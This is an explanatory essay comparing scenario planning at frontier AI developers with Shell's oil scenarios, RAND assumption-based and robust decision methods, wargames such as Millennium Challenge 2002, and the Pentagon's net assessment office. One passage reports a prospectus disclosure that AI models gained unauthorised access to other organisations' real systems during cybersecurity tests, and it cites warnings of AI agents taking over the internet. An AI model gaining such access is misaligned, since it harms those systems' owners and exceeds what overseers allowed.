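# Long-range scenario planning at frontier AI developers, compared with corporate and military foresight

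## What long-range planning is, and what outsiders can see of it in AI companies

Long-range planning prepares an organisation for conditions it may face years later. Foresight is the part of this work that studies how the future may differ from the present, to improve today's decisions. The US military and the research institute RAND used scenarios this way in the 1950s, and Royal Dutch Shell brought the method into business in the 1970s (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, 2026). Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, took it up much later, and outsiders know far less about how they do it.

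Leaders of AI companies expect major changes soon. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, estimated at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved, and doubted that society is ready. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of autonomous agents that takes over the entire internet (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). He puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

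People who believe this publish surprisingly little about how they would act in the middle of it. Anthropic's recent share prospectus, for example, has 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, by Ortutay's count, but risk factors describe what could hurt an investment. Documents that set out who would decide what in the first week of a crisis are scarce.

### The developers

Three companies supply most of the evidence. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company was working towards a share offering in 2027. Anthropic makes the Claude models and filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares. It is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this legal form obliges it to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose, the responsible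 development of advanced AI. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Its co-founder and chief executive, Demis Hassabis, stepped down in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Meta, SpaceX's AI division and several Chinese firms compete with these three and are level with them or close behind.

There is no agreed definition of a frontier developer. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a legal definition that would cover companies that develop models requiring more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

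### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

A forecast, such as Clark's "60% by 2028", is a statement of what will happen by a given date, or how probable it is. A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, offered as a possibility rather than a prediction. In *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, for instance, humanity delays superintelligence (AI smarter than people in every way) until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. *AI 2040* also recommends that course, so it is part scenario and part manifesto. Scenario planning means testing a strategy against several contrasting scenarios and changing it where it fails, so it requires more than the single story in *AI 2040*.

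A contingency plan sets out who will do what if a particular event occurs. A common example is military planning for a crisis over Taiwan. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in a RAND study, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that such a crisis demands full preparation even from people who think it unlikely. In a tabletop exercise, participants rehearse for a crisis by talking through their decisions in an invented one. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, that the company runs "preparedness exercises" that fit this description. A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan or system from the standpoint of an opponent or sceptic. Sarma and colleagues want red teams to challenge the core assumptions of the models behind influential AI forecasts. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's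 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards.

Forecasts and scenarios have different uses, though both describe the future and give dates. A manager who accepts Clark's 60% estimate learns that preparing for automated AI research is urgent, and that there may be as much as a 40% chance it won't arrive by the end of 2028. The estimate doesn't cover most of what the manager needs to know next, such as whether a rival is a month or a year behind, whether the government has stepped in, and whether the company's tools for monitoring its own models still work. The 60% includes cases where the company has a year's lead and cases where it has a month's, though a pause that makes sense in the first may achieve nothing in the second.

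Sarma and colleagues make the point about probabilities in general: a 20 percent chance of some event tells a decision-maker little about whether a given action would change that chance. Some simple arithmetic shows where the gap is. Suppose a disaster would cost L, a precaution costs C, and the precaution lowers the disaster's probability from p to q. The precaution is worth buying when

(p − q) × L > C.

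A forecast provides p. Estimating q requires a scenario, which is an account of how the disaster would unfold and where the precaution would interrupt it.

Scenarios have the opposite weakness, because each added detail makes the story more vivid but less probable. A story that needs five independent steps, each with an 80% chance, has about a one in three chance of happening (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). A company that treats one scenario as a forecast is therefore planning for something that probably won't happen, quite possibly without noticing.

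The RAND authors' way out is to use forecasts to help choose scenarios. Defence planners, they observe, argue about how likely a contingency is but do not wait for agreement before preparing for it. They pick situations that are plausible, that would matter, and that nobody is ready for. What the planner then needs is a signpost, an observable event or measurement that shows which scenario is arriving. The RAND study proposes one for AI: if AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research, plans that assume a long wait for human-level AI need revision. (Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of that study's text, with the researchers directing and checking, which is a slightly odd thing to know about a work that recommends independence from those companies.)

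### What the public evidence can show

Public evidence about the companies' planning ranges from formal policies to the recollections of former employees. Policies are the most useful for learning what a company would do, because the company commits itself in advance and outsiders can compare its later conduct with those commitments. Anthropic's policy covers risk reports, outside review of those reports and internal governance, and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. But a company can rewrite its own policy, so these commitments are binding only until the next version. Anthropic issued the first version in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

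Securities filings contain admissions that are hard to find elsewhere. Investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus, so lawyers and executives weigh the wording. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, and conceded that capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. According to Nolan, the company also told investors that it may become less able to measure how well its models' behaviour matches its intentions, and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

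All of that is much more informative about danger than about planning. Disclosing a risk protects the company if the risk comes true, so lawyers have good reason to list too many. By Mills's figures, the risk section runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta's at its own share offering, and some unknown part of that difference is legal caution. No regulator vouches for the contents, as the filing's cover makes clear. The text also kept changing, with Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) following on 17 November, three weeks after the original. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026), a newsletter writer who follows the industry, complains that the company plays the danger down "quite a lot" in order to sound normal. A very long list of risks in a very mild tone is consistent with both excessive legal caution and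 playing the danger down. Mowshowitz also observes that Anthropic does not intend to limit the pace of frontier development on its own, which is more useful here because it concerns the company's conduct.

Outside assessments can test a company's reasoning, which policies and filings cannot do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's argument that its models at the time posed very low catastrophic risk through automating research and development. Anthropic gave the reviewers unpublished material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, though the risk could still be low. On the narrow question it covers, such a review deserves more trust than anything the company writes about itself. It ranks below the filings here only because it covers so little. A verdict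 on the models of February 2026 does not show what the company would do with those of 2028, and the company controls much of what the reviewer sees.

Leaders' essays take little effort to write and commit nobody to anything, but they show which predictions a senior person will risk getting wrong in public. Clark's forecast has a date and a number, so it can be checked. His newsletter also carries a statement that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier. The statement is candid about the problem but leaves open what Anthropic or anyone else would do if those tools are never developed.

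Leaks reveal more of the planning itself, but less reliably. Curi reported in October 2026 that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately gaming out a public and political revolt after a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable but confirmed that it runs exercises, so it is fairly certain that some rehearsal happens there. The quality of the exercises is harder to judge, because nobody outside has the scenarios and the people who talk to reporters choose what to pass on. By Curi's account, the effort goes mainly into educating members of Congress, so it may be closer to political preparation than to a plan for running the company through a disaster.

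Testimony from former staff is the hardest evidence to weigh. When one researcher quit Anthropic in September 2026, warning that frontier laboratories were "gambling with our lives", a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. Those statements are good evidence of alarm among people who know the technology, but almost no evidence of which plans exist. A company may have a contingency plan that a former employee never saw, and people who leave in protest are not a random sample of the staff. Still, former staff can sometimes speak where current employees can't, and specific, checkable testimony about a planning process would deserve much more weight than general warnings.

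### What silence means

A company may have plans it does not publish, and for good reason, since a detailed response plan could help an attacker or a rival. Armies don't publish their war plans either. Some unpublished material plainly exists, because the contents list of one Anthropic risk report includes an entry that reads only "Appendix redacted". Sarma and colleagues note that the laboratories hold the most informative data on AI's role in AI research, such as internal productivity figures, and may hesitate to share it for fear of competitors, regulators and bad publicity. The absence of a public plan is therefore evidence that a company discloses little, but weaker evidence that it has planned little. How much weaker depends on how much the company could have safely revealed.

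A developer could disclose quite a lot about its planning without revealing a single scenario, including whether it has a planning team, how often the team rehearses, and who checks its work. Anthropic has recently disclosed more in writing than its rivals, partly because a share sale required it to, so it attracts more criticism for what is missing than quieter companies that may deserve it more.

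### Five questions for comparing organisations

Publishing scenarios doesn't prove that a company uses them. Chermack and colleagues describe a study by Wade and others of 24 large Australian companies that report on climate scenarios. Many treated the work as a "box-ticking" exercise, most gave little detail about their assumptions, and only some could point to a concrete change in investment, business model or risk management. Wade's group proposed six questions for managers about a scenario exercise's purpose, stakeholders, methods, numbers, assumptions and use in decisions. Five related questions suit a comparison of AI developers, oil companies and armed forces because outsiders may be able to answer them.

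1. Does the organisation consider several different futures? Three versions of the same future with faster and slower dates would hardly count. For an AI developer, the set should include at least one future in which its own strategy fails.

2. Does each future connect to a decision? The test is whether anyone can name a choice, such as a budget, a release or a hiring plan, that would have gone differently without the exercise.

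3. Are there signposts? They need a threshold and a consequence. "We will monitor developments" has neither.

4. Does anyone independent challenge the work? Insiders are bad at this for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. At NASA's Johnson Space Center in 2006, in a case that Chermack and colleagues summarise, leaders rejected scenarios from a team of outsiders to the leadership, partly because many of them thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic. They wrote replacements that kept the centre in its traditional role. The rejected idea, of a centre that links NASA with commercial and foreign partners, later shaped its alliances anyway.

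5. Does the organisation repeat the work, with an owner and a budget? OpenAI shows why a job title alone doesn't settle this. It broke up its seven-person mission alignment team, which existed to promote the company's aim that AI should benefit all of humanity, and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", as Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. By August 2026 Achiam had left the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

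## How oil companies and armed forces plan for uncertain futures

Oil companies and armed forces make expensive commitments long before they know what the future will be like. Shell's planners estimated in 1973 that a new oil facility took about five years to bring into service and fifteen to pay off. Generals order weapons for wars that may never happen. People in both fields have developed ways to plan without a reliable forecast, and they have left unusually full accounts of how those methods fail.

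### From nuclear war to oil

Scenarios began in the late 1940s, when Herman Kahn, a young analyst at RAND, started telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Nobody had any data on that kind of war. Leo Rosten, one of the film people Kahn knew in California, suggested calling the stories "scenarios", according to strategy+business' *The man who saw the future*. In Kahn's stories, each event led to the next. Millett (2011) points out in *Thinking long-term* that military planners still mostly use scenarios this way, as different paths to an expected result. Business scenarios instead describe the conditions in which a company might end up.

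Kahn left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute, which sold his approach to corporations. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) describes many corporate planners of the period as having lost faith in forecasts built on recent sales, energy use and national income, because a political upheaval does not show up in such figures until it happens. Shell introduced a forecasting system of this type, the Unified Planning Machinery, in 1965 to plan six years ahead, from the oil well to the petrol station. An internal study of the year 2000 then concluded that the steady expansion of the oil business, which the system was projecting, could not continue.

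In 1971 Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell's French subsidiary, moved to London to work on the problem with Ted Newland, a company veteran. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) is his own account of the work. It includes the failures, which makes it more useful than much of what admirers have written since.

### What is already determined

Wack's central idea was to separate what is already determined from what is uncertain. He called an element of the future predetermined if the events behind it have already happened, or almost certainly will, and only the consequences are still to come. His example was the river Ganges. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper basin, floodwater will reach Rishikesh, in the foothills, within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. This prediction is based on rain that has already fallen. A trend forecast lacks this basis because it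 assumes that the causes of past changes will continue to operate.

His team made little use of this in its first scenarios, in 1971. The four scenarios were business as usual, a tripling of the taxes that oil-producing countries charged, economic growth at half the usual rate, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. Each was consistent and together they covered a wide range, but Shell's top managers had no idea what to do next.

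According to Wack, these managers were used to uncertainty. They regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling in places where they might find nothing. But in exploration they had geological theory, comparisons with similar rock formations, and familiar ways of spreading the risk. The scenarios described uncertainties but gave managers no way to judge them.

To find out what was already determined, the planners studied the producing countries one at a time and asked what each government would want. Iran's reserves would start to shrink within about five years, after which it would benefit more from higher prices than from higher output. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, and inflation would erode money in the bank but not oil left in the ground. Wack concluded that no country had both plenty of oil and plenty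 of use for the income. In the United States, gas production had levelled off, nuclear plants were late, and imports were about to grow faster than ever. Producers could not follow their own interests and also meet consumers' demand. A disruption was therefore predetermined, but its timing, how high prices would go and how governments would react were uncertain.

In September 1972 Wack presented six scenarios to Shell's top managers, in two families. In one family the disruption came in 1975, and the scenarios differed in who dealt with it: private companies, governments, or nobody. The other family was designed to expose the weakness of what most of Shell believed, that there would somehow be enough oil. It assumed this was true and spelled out what that would require. One of its scenarios needed three miracles. First, explorers would have to find huge reserves in every promising region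 at once, though Shell's own exploration staff gave each region only a 30% chance. (If the odds were independent, the chance of success in just three regions would be 0.3^3, or about 3%.) Second, producing countries would have to pump their oil to suit their customers. Third, there could be no wars, accidents or unusual peaks in demand, because there would be no spare capacity left anywhere.

That got the managers' attention, and the planners thought they had succeeded. Over the following months they found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. Wack concluded that managers make decisions using a mental model of how their business works, which he called the microcosm. A report that didn't change this model wouldn't change their decisions, so from then on he tried to change the model itself.

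Shell's team therefore built the 1973 scenarios around particular people's beliefs and treated the disruption as the normal case. It told managers who ran oil fields that they were about to lose most of their concessions. It told refiners and shippers, who had always relied on a year or two of growth to make up for building too much, that they were about to be in a low-growth industry. For anyone still tempted to expand, the team added two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early.

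Some planners at Oxford now begin with the assumptions behind a company's strategy, which is where Wack ended up. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, call the unspoken future on which a strategy rests the company's "ghost scenario", and they build every other scenario to contradict it. At Fazer, a Finnish food company, interviews with senior managers in 2024 produced 15 shared assumptions, from which planners and managers picked three or four to challenge. The company had thought about climate change mainly in terms of cutting its own emissions. A scenario in which those efforts failed made managers consider what would happen to the crops they buy. Burt and Wright, in *Pre-determined elements in the business environment*, find that people who study uncertainty in business pay little attention to the other half of Wack's method,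 identifying what is already predetermined. This is a pity, because without that half scenario planning can become a list of things that might happen.

### The two-by-two grid

Most people who have attended a scenario workshop will have seen a different method, which produces four scenarios from two uncertainties. The following example, an oil company in 1972, shows roughly how it works.

1. Choose a decision. Suppose the company must decide whether to build a large new refinery.
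2. List the forces that could make the decision turn out well or badly, such as demand for petrol, new oil discoveries, the policies of producing countries, inflation and taxes.
3. Set aside the forces that are reasonably predictable. They belong in every scenario.
4. Rank the rest by how much they matter to the decision and how uncertain they are, and keep the top two. They should be independent of each other, or some of the combinations will make no sense.
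5. Cross the two to get four combinations, and write an account of how the world could arrive at each.
6. Test the decision in all four. If the refinery loses money in one, look for a change that would limit the loss, and for an early sign that this future is on its way.

With producers' output and consumer governments' reactions as the two uncertainties, the grid might look like this.

| | Governments leave oil to the market | Governments intervene |
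|---|---|---|
| **Producers keep raising output** | Expansion as usual; the refinery pays | Cheap oil, but national rules decide who may sell it |
| **Producers hold output back** | Prices jump; refineries stand partly idle | Rationing, price controls and oil deals between states |

The grid is quick to use, anyone can learn it in a morning, and a group using it has to write down at least one future it dislikes. Wack tried it in France in 1970, crossing large or small supplies of natural gas with a liberalised or unchanged oil regime. He was disappointed, because combining obvious uncertainties gave him obvious strategies that contradicted one another. The oil grid has a worse fault. If Wack was right about the producers, its whole top row was impossible, but managers who see that row filling half the table are encouraged to go on believing in it. A group could discover this only in step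 3, which people tend to rush in workshops.

The grid method is often wrongly credited to Shell. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), who interviewed almost every surviving member of Shell's scenario team, say in *Living in the Futures* that grids were never central to its work. Peter Schwartz, who ran the team in the early 1980s, later promoted them at the Global Business Network, a consultancy. Shell experimented with the number of scenarios, found that managers offered three would settle on the middle one, and from 1989 normally used two.

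Using four scenarios doesn't stop planners from evading an unwelcome one either. Art Kleiner, who wrote the strategy+business profile of Wack, once ran an exercise for an internet provider at the height of the dot-com boom. The group produced three futures of easy success and one called "Gruel", in which venture capital dried up. Preparing for it would have meant saving cash and finding income quickly. Kleiner could not get the group to take Gruel seriously, and the company no longer exists.

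### Did the scenarios help Shell?

Shell's official account is that scenarios helped the company enormously. In a book celebrating forty years of scenarios, Shell (2013) says that the 1973 oil crisis shocked the world but not Shell. It puts the gains in the billions of dollars, from refineries and other installations that the company sold or chose not to replace, but gives no calculation. Historians and some former insiders have since gone through the records, and their findings cast doubt on Shell's account.

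Wack's team at Shell foresaw the direction of the change in oil prices but badly underestimated its size. Crude rose from about $2.50 a barrel to $11 within weeks in late 1973. According to Kleiner's profile, Shell's planners had warned of a price as high as $10. But Michael Jefferson, who joined as chief economist in January 1974, went back to the scenario books and found lower figures. In *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, Jefferson (2022) reports that in January 1971 the planners could not imagine more than $2.75 by 1975, and that in January 1973 the highest price in any scenario, "Energy Crisis", was $6.15. Jefferson had privately given Shell's chairman a guess of $10 to $12, so he has an interest in the comparison, but he cites documents by date and page, which Kleiner does not.

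Other oil companies saw it coming too. Andersson (2020) notes in *Ghost in a Shell* that a BP study had foreseen producers restricting supply, and Turnbull (2022) writes in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* that other companies also warned governments of shortages. Kleiner, who is no sceptic, writes that everybody in the industry knew change was coming in the Arab world and nobody was prepared to do anything about it. If so, Wack's work should be judged by whether Shell did more than its rivals to prepare.

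The best-documented decision linked to Shell's scenarios is an embarrassing one. One of the 1971 scenarios had coal and nuclear power supplying a much larger share of the world's energy. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a new type of reactor. By 1981 Shell had concluded that the reactor could never be built profitably and had sold its share back to Gulf. The head of planning at the time later said that his colleagues' work had "resulted directly" in the investments in coal and nuclear energy. Scenarios evidently could influence Shell's investments, including ones that turned out badly.

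Andersson, who worked in the scenario archive at Oxford, doubts that foresight was the main purpose of Shell's scenarios. In her reading, Shell used them to defend its place in a world where producing countries wanted control of their oil and environmentalists wanted limits on growth. The scenarios repeatedly contrasted an attractive world of free markets and confident multinationals with an ugly one of state control, and Shell showed them to governments as well as to its own managers. She also found almost nothing in the archive about the climatic effects of burning fossil fuels before the late 1980s. Wack wanted planners to identify events that had already happened but whose consequences had yet to unfold. The carbon dioxide already in the air fit that description, but his team mostly overlooked it.

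Fosbrook goes further, questioning whether the scenarios affected Shell's operations much, and attributes the legend largely to business schools and the consultants who later sold the method. Turnbull welcomes this skepticism but finds evidence in Wack's papers that the work influenced the company, and shows that it also influenced the British government.

Shell's defenders have responded to criticism by making more modest claims for its scenarios. Wilkinson and Kupers, one a former Shell scenario planner and the other a former Shell executive, write that they have "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating events better than other companies. They think scenarios aimed at a particular project or country led to better decisions, while the global ones helped only indirectly, by giving managers in scattered companies a common language and letting them discuss awkward possibilities without taking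 sides. Their most persuasive example shows that a company that has practised can respond quickly even if it predicted nothing. In 2008, the planners presented scenarios of recession and recovery to Shell's executive committee within days of the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers.

This weaker claim seems about right for 1973 as well. Shell had a name for what was happening and some idea of what each part of the business should do. But Wack concedes that the embargo itself convinced the managers who still doubted him, so nobody can tell how many would have acted if the crisis had come in 1975, as he had assumed in his scenarios. The gains also didn't last on their own. Top managers largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s, and the team was nearly shut down at least three times. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) observe in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* that Shell had to train people,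 coordinate the work and redesign its whole planning system for the method to last. Controlled studies are needed to tell whether scenario planning improves decisions in general, because one company's experience isn't enough evidence.

Shell now publishes scenarios on energy and AI. In a notice presumably written by lawyers, it accurately describes them as one of many things it considers, rather than its strategy or business plan.

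### Starting from the plan

While Wack began with the outside world and worked towards the managers' assumptions, James Dewar and colleagues at RAND started with the assumptions. They developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union, the enemy in most of the Army's plans, was collapsing. Dewar later described the method in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002).

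In assumption-based planning, planners take an existing plan and ask what must be true for it to work. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change in the plan, and vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. Planners can ignore assumptions that aren't both. For each one that is, they look for signposts that it is starting to fail, shaping actions to help keep it true, and hedging actions to prepare the organisation in case it fails.

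Shell planned its refineries on the assumption that crude oil would be available at about the current price when they opened. Signposts in 1972 suggested this might change. In February the trade press quoted the Saudi oil minister as saying that oil left in the ground could be far more profitable than money in the bank, and that same year Kuwait capped its production. Shell also tried to shape events. A May 1973 report, which Turnbull describes, urged consuming countries to cut waste and show that they had alternatives to oil, so that producers would have less power over them. Shell's nuclear investment, which was partly a hedge, illustrates that a hedge costs money whether or not the danger arrives, and so needs as much scrutiny as the original plan.

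Assumption-based planning is inexpensive and doesn't require agreement on probabilities, but it needs a written plan, or at least managers willing to say in an interview what they are counting on. It also depends heavily on who looks for the assumptions, since people who share an assumption are the least likely to notice it.

### Strategies that hold up in many futures

Robert Lempert, also at RAND, used computers to address the same difficulty. Four or six scenarios are a tiny sample of what could happen. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes proposed testing strategies against hundreds or thousands of futures and choosing one that does tolerably well in most of them, even if it is the best in none. They and others developed this into a method called robust decision making.

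An analyst starts with several candidate strategies, a list of uncertainties, a measure of success, and a computer model that calculates how each strategy performs under given conditions. The computer tests every strategy against a very large number of combinations of uncertain conditions. Another program then identifies what the failures have in common. The analyst uses this to revise the strategy and runs the tests again.

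One common yardstick is regret, the gap between what a strategy achieves in some future and what the best available strategy would have achieved there:

regret(strategy, future) = best result possible in that future − result of the strategy in that future.

Suppose, for example, that the company can build a full-sized refinery, build a half-sized one, or wait, and that the oil shock comes in 1, 5 or 15 years. The profits below, in millions of dollars, are invented.

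| | Shock in 1 year | Shock in 5 years | Shock in 15 years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Build all** | −60 | 25 | 100 | 60 |
| **Build half** | −25 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| **Wait** | 0 | 5 | 10 | 90 |

If the shock comes in one year, waiting is best, and building half has a regret of 25, meaning it leaves the company 25 worse off than waiting would have. The regret from building half is 5 if the shock comes in 5 years and 40 if it comes in 15. Building half is never the best choice, but its largest regret, 40, is lower than that of either alternative. A manager can work this out without deciding how likely an early shock is. Wack did a version of the same calculation by hand with his phantom scenarios.

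Looking for what the failures have in common is often more useful than finding the winning strategy. When Lempert and David Groves studied the long-term plan of a water agency in southern California, they found that it got into serious trouble mainly when three conditions coincided: a much drier climate, a sharp drop in imported water, and less rain soaking through to the groundwater. Together these conditions form a scenario that came from the analysis rather than from what somebody found interesting in a workshop, and planners can use it to decide what to monitor.

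The weak point is the model. Water engineers understand reservoirs well enough to simulate them, but nobody can model the behavior of a rival company or a frightened government equally well, and running a poor model ten thousand times doesn't make it more accurate. Large models are also hard to change once people depend on them. Shell built a large model of the world's energy system for its 2007 scenarios, and Wilkinson and Kupers list three major events in the next few years that did not fit it: the financial crisis, the American shale-gas boom, and Germany's decision to speed up its move to renewable energy after the Fukushima accident.

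### Wargames and red teams

Armed forces have long modelled opponents by having people play them. In a wargame, two or more sides make decisions in an invented conflict, umpires work out the results, and the players respond with new decisions. Prussian officers trained this way in the 1820s. Between the world wars, the US Naval War College repeatedly played out a war against Japan, and Admiral Chester Nimitz said after the war that almost nothing in the Pacific had surprised him except the kamikaze attacks.

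A wargame is useful for showing planners how their plan looks to someone who wants to defeat it. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped design crisis games for American officials around 1960, remarked that however hard a person thinks, he cannot list the things that would never occur to him. An opponent can think of some of them. In many tabletop exercises, by contrast, the organisers write the crisis in advance and nobody on the other side is trying to win. A wargame is poor evidence about who would win, since a different player or a luckier roll of the dice might reverse the result.

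Red teams often play the enemy in such games, but some try to break into a building or a computer network with the owner's permission. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA set up a small group, the Red Cell, to write analyses that deliberately departed from the agency's view. In 2004 the US Army opened a school at Fort Leavenworth to train officers in this sort of criticism. The technique is fairly easy to teach, but a successful red team is much harder to protect because it has embarrassed someone senior.

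A classic example of a planner overriding a war game's result comes from the spring of 1942, when Japanese officers gamed their coming attack on Midway. According to Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, naval officers who wrote a history of the battle, an umpire ruled that American bombers had sunk two Japanese carriers. The admiral in charge reduced the number of hits so that only one sank, and that carrier was back in play for the next stage of the game. In the actual battle that June, the Americans sank four Japanese carriers, including those two.

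### Millennium Challenge 2002

Sixty years later the United States did something similar, at far greater expense, with Millennium Challenge 2002, the largest exercise of its kind that the American military had ever held. It cost about $250 million, took two years to prepare, and involved some 13,500 people, partly in computer simulations and partly with real troops, ships and aircraft. The US Joint Forces Command ran it that July and August to test new ideas about warfare. The theory was that better sensors, shared databases and precise weapons would let American forces understand an enemy so thoroughly that they could defeat it before it could react.

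The scenario was set in 2007. An American force, the blue team, faced a hostile state in the Persian Gulf much like Iran or Iraq. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general and a known sceptic about the new ideas, commanded the hostile state's forces, the red team. Joint Forces Command had promised that the red team would be free to try to win.

The blue team opened with an ultimatum that amounted to a demand for surrender. Van Riper expected an attack whatever he answered, so he struck first. He knew the Americans would listen to radio and telephone traffic, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier, hid signals in the call to prayer, and used lights to signal aircraft to take off. After finding the American fleet with small boats, he launched a single salvo of cruise missiles from land, ships and aircraft that overwhelmed its defences, then sent in boats packed with explosives. Within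 minutes, the Americans had lost an aircraft carrier and most of its escorts in the simulation. Accounts of the total range from sixteen to nineteen ships. In a real war, perhaps 20,000 people would have died.

The controllers restored the ships to the simulation and continued the exercise. That decision was defensible by itself. Thousands of troops had gathered for live landings that they could practise only in those weeks, and General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that ending the exercise on its first day would waste the rest. Some of Van Riper's critics add that his attack looked more effective than it should have because the simulation put the ships unrealistically close to shore and handled their defences badly. A sensible organiser might have recorded the defeat, asked how much of it was due to the software, and started again.

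The controllers' next decisions are harder to excuse. They told the red team to switch on its air-defence radars where blue aircraft could destroy them, and to leave some units in the open. They also forbade it to shoot at the planes carrying American airborne troops. When Van Riper gave orders that conflicted with the schedule, his staff were told to do something else. He stepped down as commander about six days in, stayed on as an adviser so that his team would not suffer, and wrote a critical report, which the military classified. Newspapers reported the story that August.

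Joint Forces Command denied rigging anything and announced that the exercise had validated its main ideas. In its own long report, released years later, the command conceded that the controllers had restricted the red team until the ending was scripted. Van Riper objected mainly to the claim of validation. He could accept that a training event needs a timetable, but the command had combined a rehearsal, which has to continue, with an experiment, which has to be able to fail, and then reported the rehearsal's results as experimental results. The red team had found a way to beat the plan on the first day, but this finding could not change the command's conclusions because the people whose ideas were being tested also employed the umpires.

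### Net assessment

Wargames deal with a campaign that lasts weeks, while the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment studied competition over decades. Andrew Marshall, a former RAND analyst, directed the office from its creation in 1973 until 2015. A net assessment compares one's own side with a rival over a long period, including factors that budgets and weapon counts leave out, such as how each side trains, organises itself, makes decisions and repeats its mistakes. Marshall thought most strategists failed by answering the wrong question too quickly. He insisted that his analysts diagnose problems and leave recommendations to others.

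In the early 1970s the CIA put Soviet military spending at roughly 6% of national output. Marshall thought this was far too low, because the economy was smaller than it looked and much of the spending was hidden, and he pressed the point until the agency doubled its estimate in 1976. The revision meant that the same weapons took up a larger share of the Soviet economy than the CIA had believed, so the United States could choose projects that were expensive for Moscow to answer, such as bombers that forced it to defend an immense border.

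The office was small and often told defence secretaries things they had no immediate use for. It lasted because a series of secretaries protected it and because Marshall stayed for more than forty years. Critics, including Senator Charles Grassley, complained that it spent money on outside studies of doubtful value and produced too few net assessments of its own. Most of its reports were secret, so outsiders could not confirm or refute these complaints.

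In March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office closed and its staff reassigned, and called for a plan to rebuild it in line with the department's strategic priorities. Marshall's office was useful largely because it could tell a secretary that his priorities were mistaken, which will be difficult for an office designed to fit those priorities.

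## The case for planning one step at a time

Andrew Marshall's office tried to look decades ahead. AI developers have mostly chosen to look about one model ahead in their published plans. They think nobody can describe advanced AI well enough in advance to plan for it in detail, so a company should measure what its newest model can do, prepare for the next one, and repeat. Shell's record gives this view some support, since even Wack's team badly underestimated the price of oil.

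### Learning from release

OpenAI's version of the argument grew out of its release of GPT-2, a text generator that is weak by today's standards. In February 2019 the company held back the full model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Over the next nine months it released larger and larger versions, looked for misuse, found little, and then published the whole model. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, admits that the worry was misplaced but credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", which means releasing each new level of capability to the public, learning from what people do with it, and adjusting before the next release.

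In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned and complained that safety was losing out to new products. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the company's approach in a public statement, which Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reprints in full. "There's no proven playbook for how to navigate the path to AGI," they wrote. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) They also admitted that they couldn't imagine every possible future scenario. They concluded that OpenAI needed a very tight feedback loop and rigorous testing, whereas a scenario planner would probably have looked for more scenarios.

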